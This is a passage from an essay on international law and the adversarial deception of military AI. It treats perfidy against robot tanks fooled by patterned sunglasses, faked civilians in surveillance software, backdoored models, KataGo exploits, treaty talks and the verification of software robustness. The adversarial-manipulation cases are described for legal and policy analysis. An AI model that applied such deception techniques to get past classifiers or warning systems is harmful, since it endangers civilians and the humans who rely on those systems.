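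Boothby's rule works less well when the deceiver has safer options. Under it, an army that diverted a weapon into a town when it could have diverted it into a lake would also escape an attacker's duties, as long as it had no preference between the two. Kwik's rule would require that army to consider diverting the weapon into the lake.

### Can a machine be the victim of perfidy?

Suppose Beta's soldiers wear sunglasses with a pattern that makes Alpha's robot tank classify them as staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The tank holds its fire, and the soldiers walk up and destroy it. Wearing red crosses to fool a human crew in the same way would be a clear abuse of protected status.

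Kwik leans towards the view that only a person can be the victim of perfidy, since a machine follows its programming and has no confidence to betray. The opposing view is that an autonomous tank carries out its owner's will, so deceiving it deceives the owner. The case for calling the deception perfidy is stronger if the software shows the label to a human operator, who then cancels a strike.

Kwik's view fits the wording of Article 37, which refers to the adversary's belief and confidence, but it fits the article's purpose less well. An owner who programs a weapon to spare medical staff is relying on the enemy not to abuse that rule. If the enemy can abuse it freely, the owner has a reason to remove it, and if the owner does, real medical staff lose the protection.

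The deceiver may also not know why the trick works. Beta can see that the tank doesn't attack soldiers who wear the sunglasses, but not whether its software labels them as, say, ICRC staff or trees. Perfidy requires an intention to betray the enemy's trust in legal protection, which is hard to show if Beta didn't know that protection was involved. Kwik suggests that a deceiver who deliberately produces a protected label is easier to condemn than one who produces it by accident.

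That could reward a force for not learning the label. One possible answer is to treat a deceiver who learns the label, or deliberately avoids learning it, like one who chose it. An army that tested its sunglasses on a captured tank could usually read the label, so it couldn't plausibly claim ignorance. A separate rule in the Protocol forbids misuse of the red cross emblem, so it covers someone who wears a real red cross to fool a machine in any case.

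A similar question is whether faking the presence of civilians counts as human shielding. Beta could make Alpha's surveillance software report dozens of civilians on the roof of a military building, so that Alpha calls off a strike. Kwik's first instinct is that this doesn't count, because no civilians are in danger. He compares it to spreading a false rumour that civilians live next to an arms depot, but accepts that there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

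The framework is even harder to apply to newer systems. If Beta deceives decision-support software, a person still makes the final choice, so a court might have to decide whether that person reasonably trusted the advice and whether Beta could foresee that they would. If Beta inserts false messages into a swarm whose members react to each other, neither side may be able to predict the result, even if both try. The Lieber Institute article acknowledges that in that case, a test based on foreseeable harm gives no clear answer about who is responsible.

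### What the owner still has to do

Alpha keeps its own duties even if Beta is the attacker, and one side's violation doesn't release the other from its obligations. Alpha must take constant care to spare civilians, monitor its weapons and intervene when they become dangerous. Boothby argues that owners must do everything feasible to protect their systems against known kinds of interference that would make them indiscriminate. Directive 3000.09 imposes a similar requirement on American weapons as a matter of policy.

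Kwik would hold an owner responsible only for deceptions that the owner could foresee and identify. An owner who trained a model on unchecked internet data is easier to blame than one who took every reasonable precaution and still missed a sophisticated backdoor.

Alpha could have expected this general kind of deception, because researchers had published the turtle experiment years earlier, though no one could expect it to know which pattern would fool its guns. The number of deaths also counts against Alpha. A supervisor who saw the guns shoot one shopper should have stopped them before they shot dozens, and a gun that fires too quickly for anyone to stop it probably shouldn't be near a market.

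### Agreements to avoid accidents

The law of war mostly applies once fighting has begun. States have also discussed rules to keep a machine's mistake from starting a fight. In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international Autonomous Incidents Agreement. They modeled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their warships would keep clear of each other and wouldn't simulate attacks. The two navies also agreed to meet regularly to discuss incidents.

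A version for autonomous systems could include similar rules for crewless ships and aircraft, and a channel for asking whether a strange manoeuvre was a malfunction or an attack. A ban on simulated attacks would also limit what states could learn about a rival's systems, because provoking a machine is one of the best ways to find out how it reacts.

Rules of the road make machines predictable, and an opponent can exploit predictable behaviour. If a crewless patrol boat always gives way to a ship approaching from one side, the crews of a few fishing boats could steer it wherever they liked. This weakness is probably acceptable in peacetime, when a collision is the greater danger. In wartime the owner could switch to different software, though that software would have been used less in the open.

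The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, isn't legally binding. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. States that endorse it agree to test their military AI, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures would make exploitation harder, but they apply only to a state's own systems, so a state could follow all of them and still look for flaws in other states' systems.

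### Leaving nuclear command alone

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was significant because the two countries are rivals and China had not endorsed the Political Declaration. But it was short and covered only the decision itself, so a president who launched because manipulated software falsely reported an incoming attack would still be acting consistently with it.

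Some analysts have proposed that states promise not to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. In 2014, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, recommended seeking such an understanding about cyber intrusions. The promise could also rule out deceiving the AI that warns of attacks. It would address the danger that Gartzke and Lindsay describe, in which one side secretly knows that the other's deterrent won't work.

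Both sides would benefit if both kept a promise to leave each other's nuclear command systems alone, but each has a reason to cheat. A state that expects nuclear war may want any chance to stop the other side's missiles, and spying on a rival's command system can give warning of an attack. The victim of an intrusion may be unable to tell whether the intruder meant to spy or to sabotage. The promise is even harder to keep where the same satellites and networks serve nuclear and conventional forces, because a state would have to spare equipment that it would normally attack in a conventional war.

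### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Their review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

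*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) gives the same outcome.

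The convention's expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument, and states will decide later whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see it less favorably. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The experts may still produce a good text, but the United States and Russia will be able to block a binding version in 2028, as they could in 2026.

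States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere, as other governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Support is broad, with 163 states backing a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either earlier treaty and might stay out of this one too.

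The negotiators have mainly argued about what owners may let their weapons do, so even a binding treaty might leave open who is responsible when an enemy deceives a weapon. The expert group could clarify the law, without banning any weapon, by settling the point on which Kwik and the *Oslo Manual* differ.

### How would anyone check?

Inspectors can count missiles, and satellites can photograph the silos. It is much harder to check a promise about the weaknesses of software.

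Suppose Alpha wants to prove to Beta that its missile-warning software is hard to fool, so that Beta won't be tempted to strike first. Alpha could let Beta's inspectors try 300 deceptions. If all of them fail, the inspectors can be 95% confident that deceptions of that kind work less than about 1% of the time, but they learn very little about other kinds. KataGo could have passed a test like this against its old attackers and still lost to a new one. A stronger test would give the inspectors a working copy to attack for as long as they liked, but that would also give Beta what it needs to find a flaw.

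Alpha could test the software itself and publish only the results, but Beta would have little reason to believe them. A neutral laboratory might help if both sides trusted it to protect the software's secrets from theft.

Cryptography can solve part of the problem. A program can compute a short code, called a fingerprint, from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the fingerprint. Alpha could have the laboratory test one version of its software and then show Beta that the fingerprint hasn't changed, without revealing the software. Beta would still need proof that the real system was running that version. Alpha would also have to repeat the process after every update, which would discourage it from repairing flaws quickly.

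Proving that a state holds no exploits is harder still, because an exploit may be only a piece of knowledge. Kellin Pelrine learned to beat KataGo by studying game records, and an inspector would then have had nothing to find except what he remembered. Beta could list every flaw it knows, but Alpha couldn't be sure that the list was complete. The list might also reveal how Beta had obtained the information, and Alpha would repair the flaws, so Beta would lose its exploits whether or not Alpha disclosed its own.

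States can check promises about visible behaviour more easily than promises not to deceive a rival's warning software, because a successful deception may look like an ordinary error. Both navies can see whether a ship simulated an attack, for example, which is one reason to start with something like the Autonomous Incidents Agreement.

The same secrecy makes the law harder to enforce. To prove that Beta's turtles caused the massacre, Alpha would have to show outsiders how its guns classified them, and perhaps let independent experts repeat the test. Alpha's other enemies would then learn that the pattern works. If Alpha keeps the records secret, Beta can say that the guns malfunctioned, and nobody outside Alpha could disprove it.
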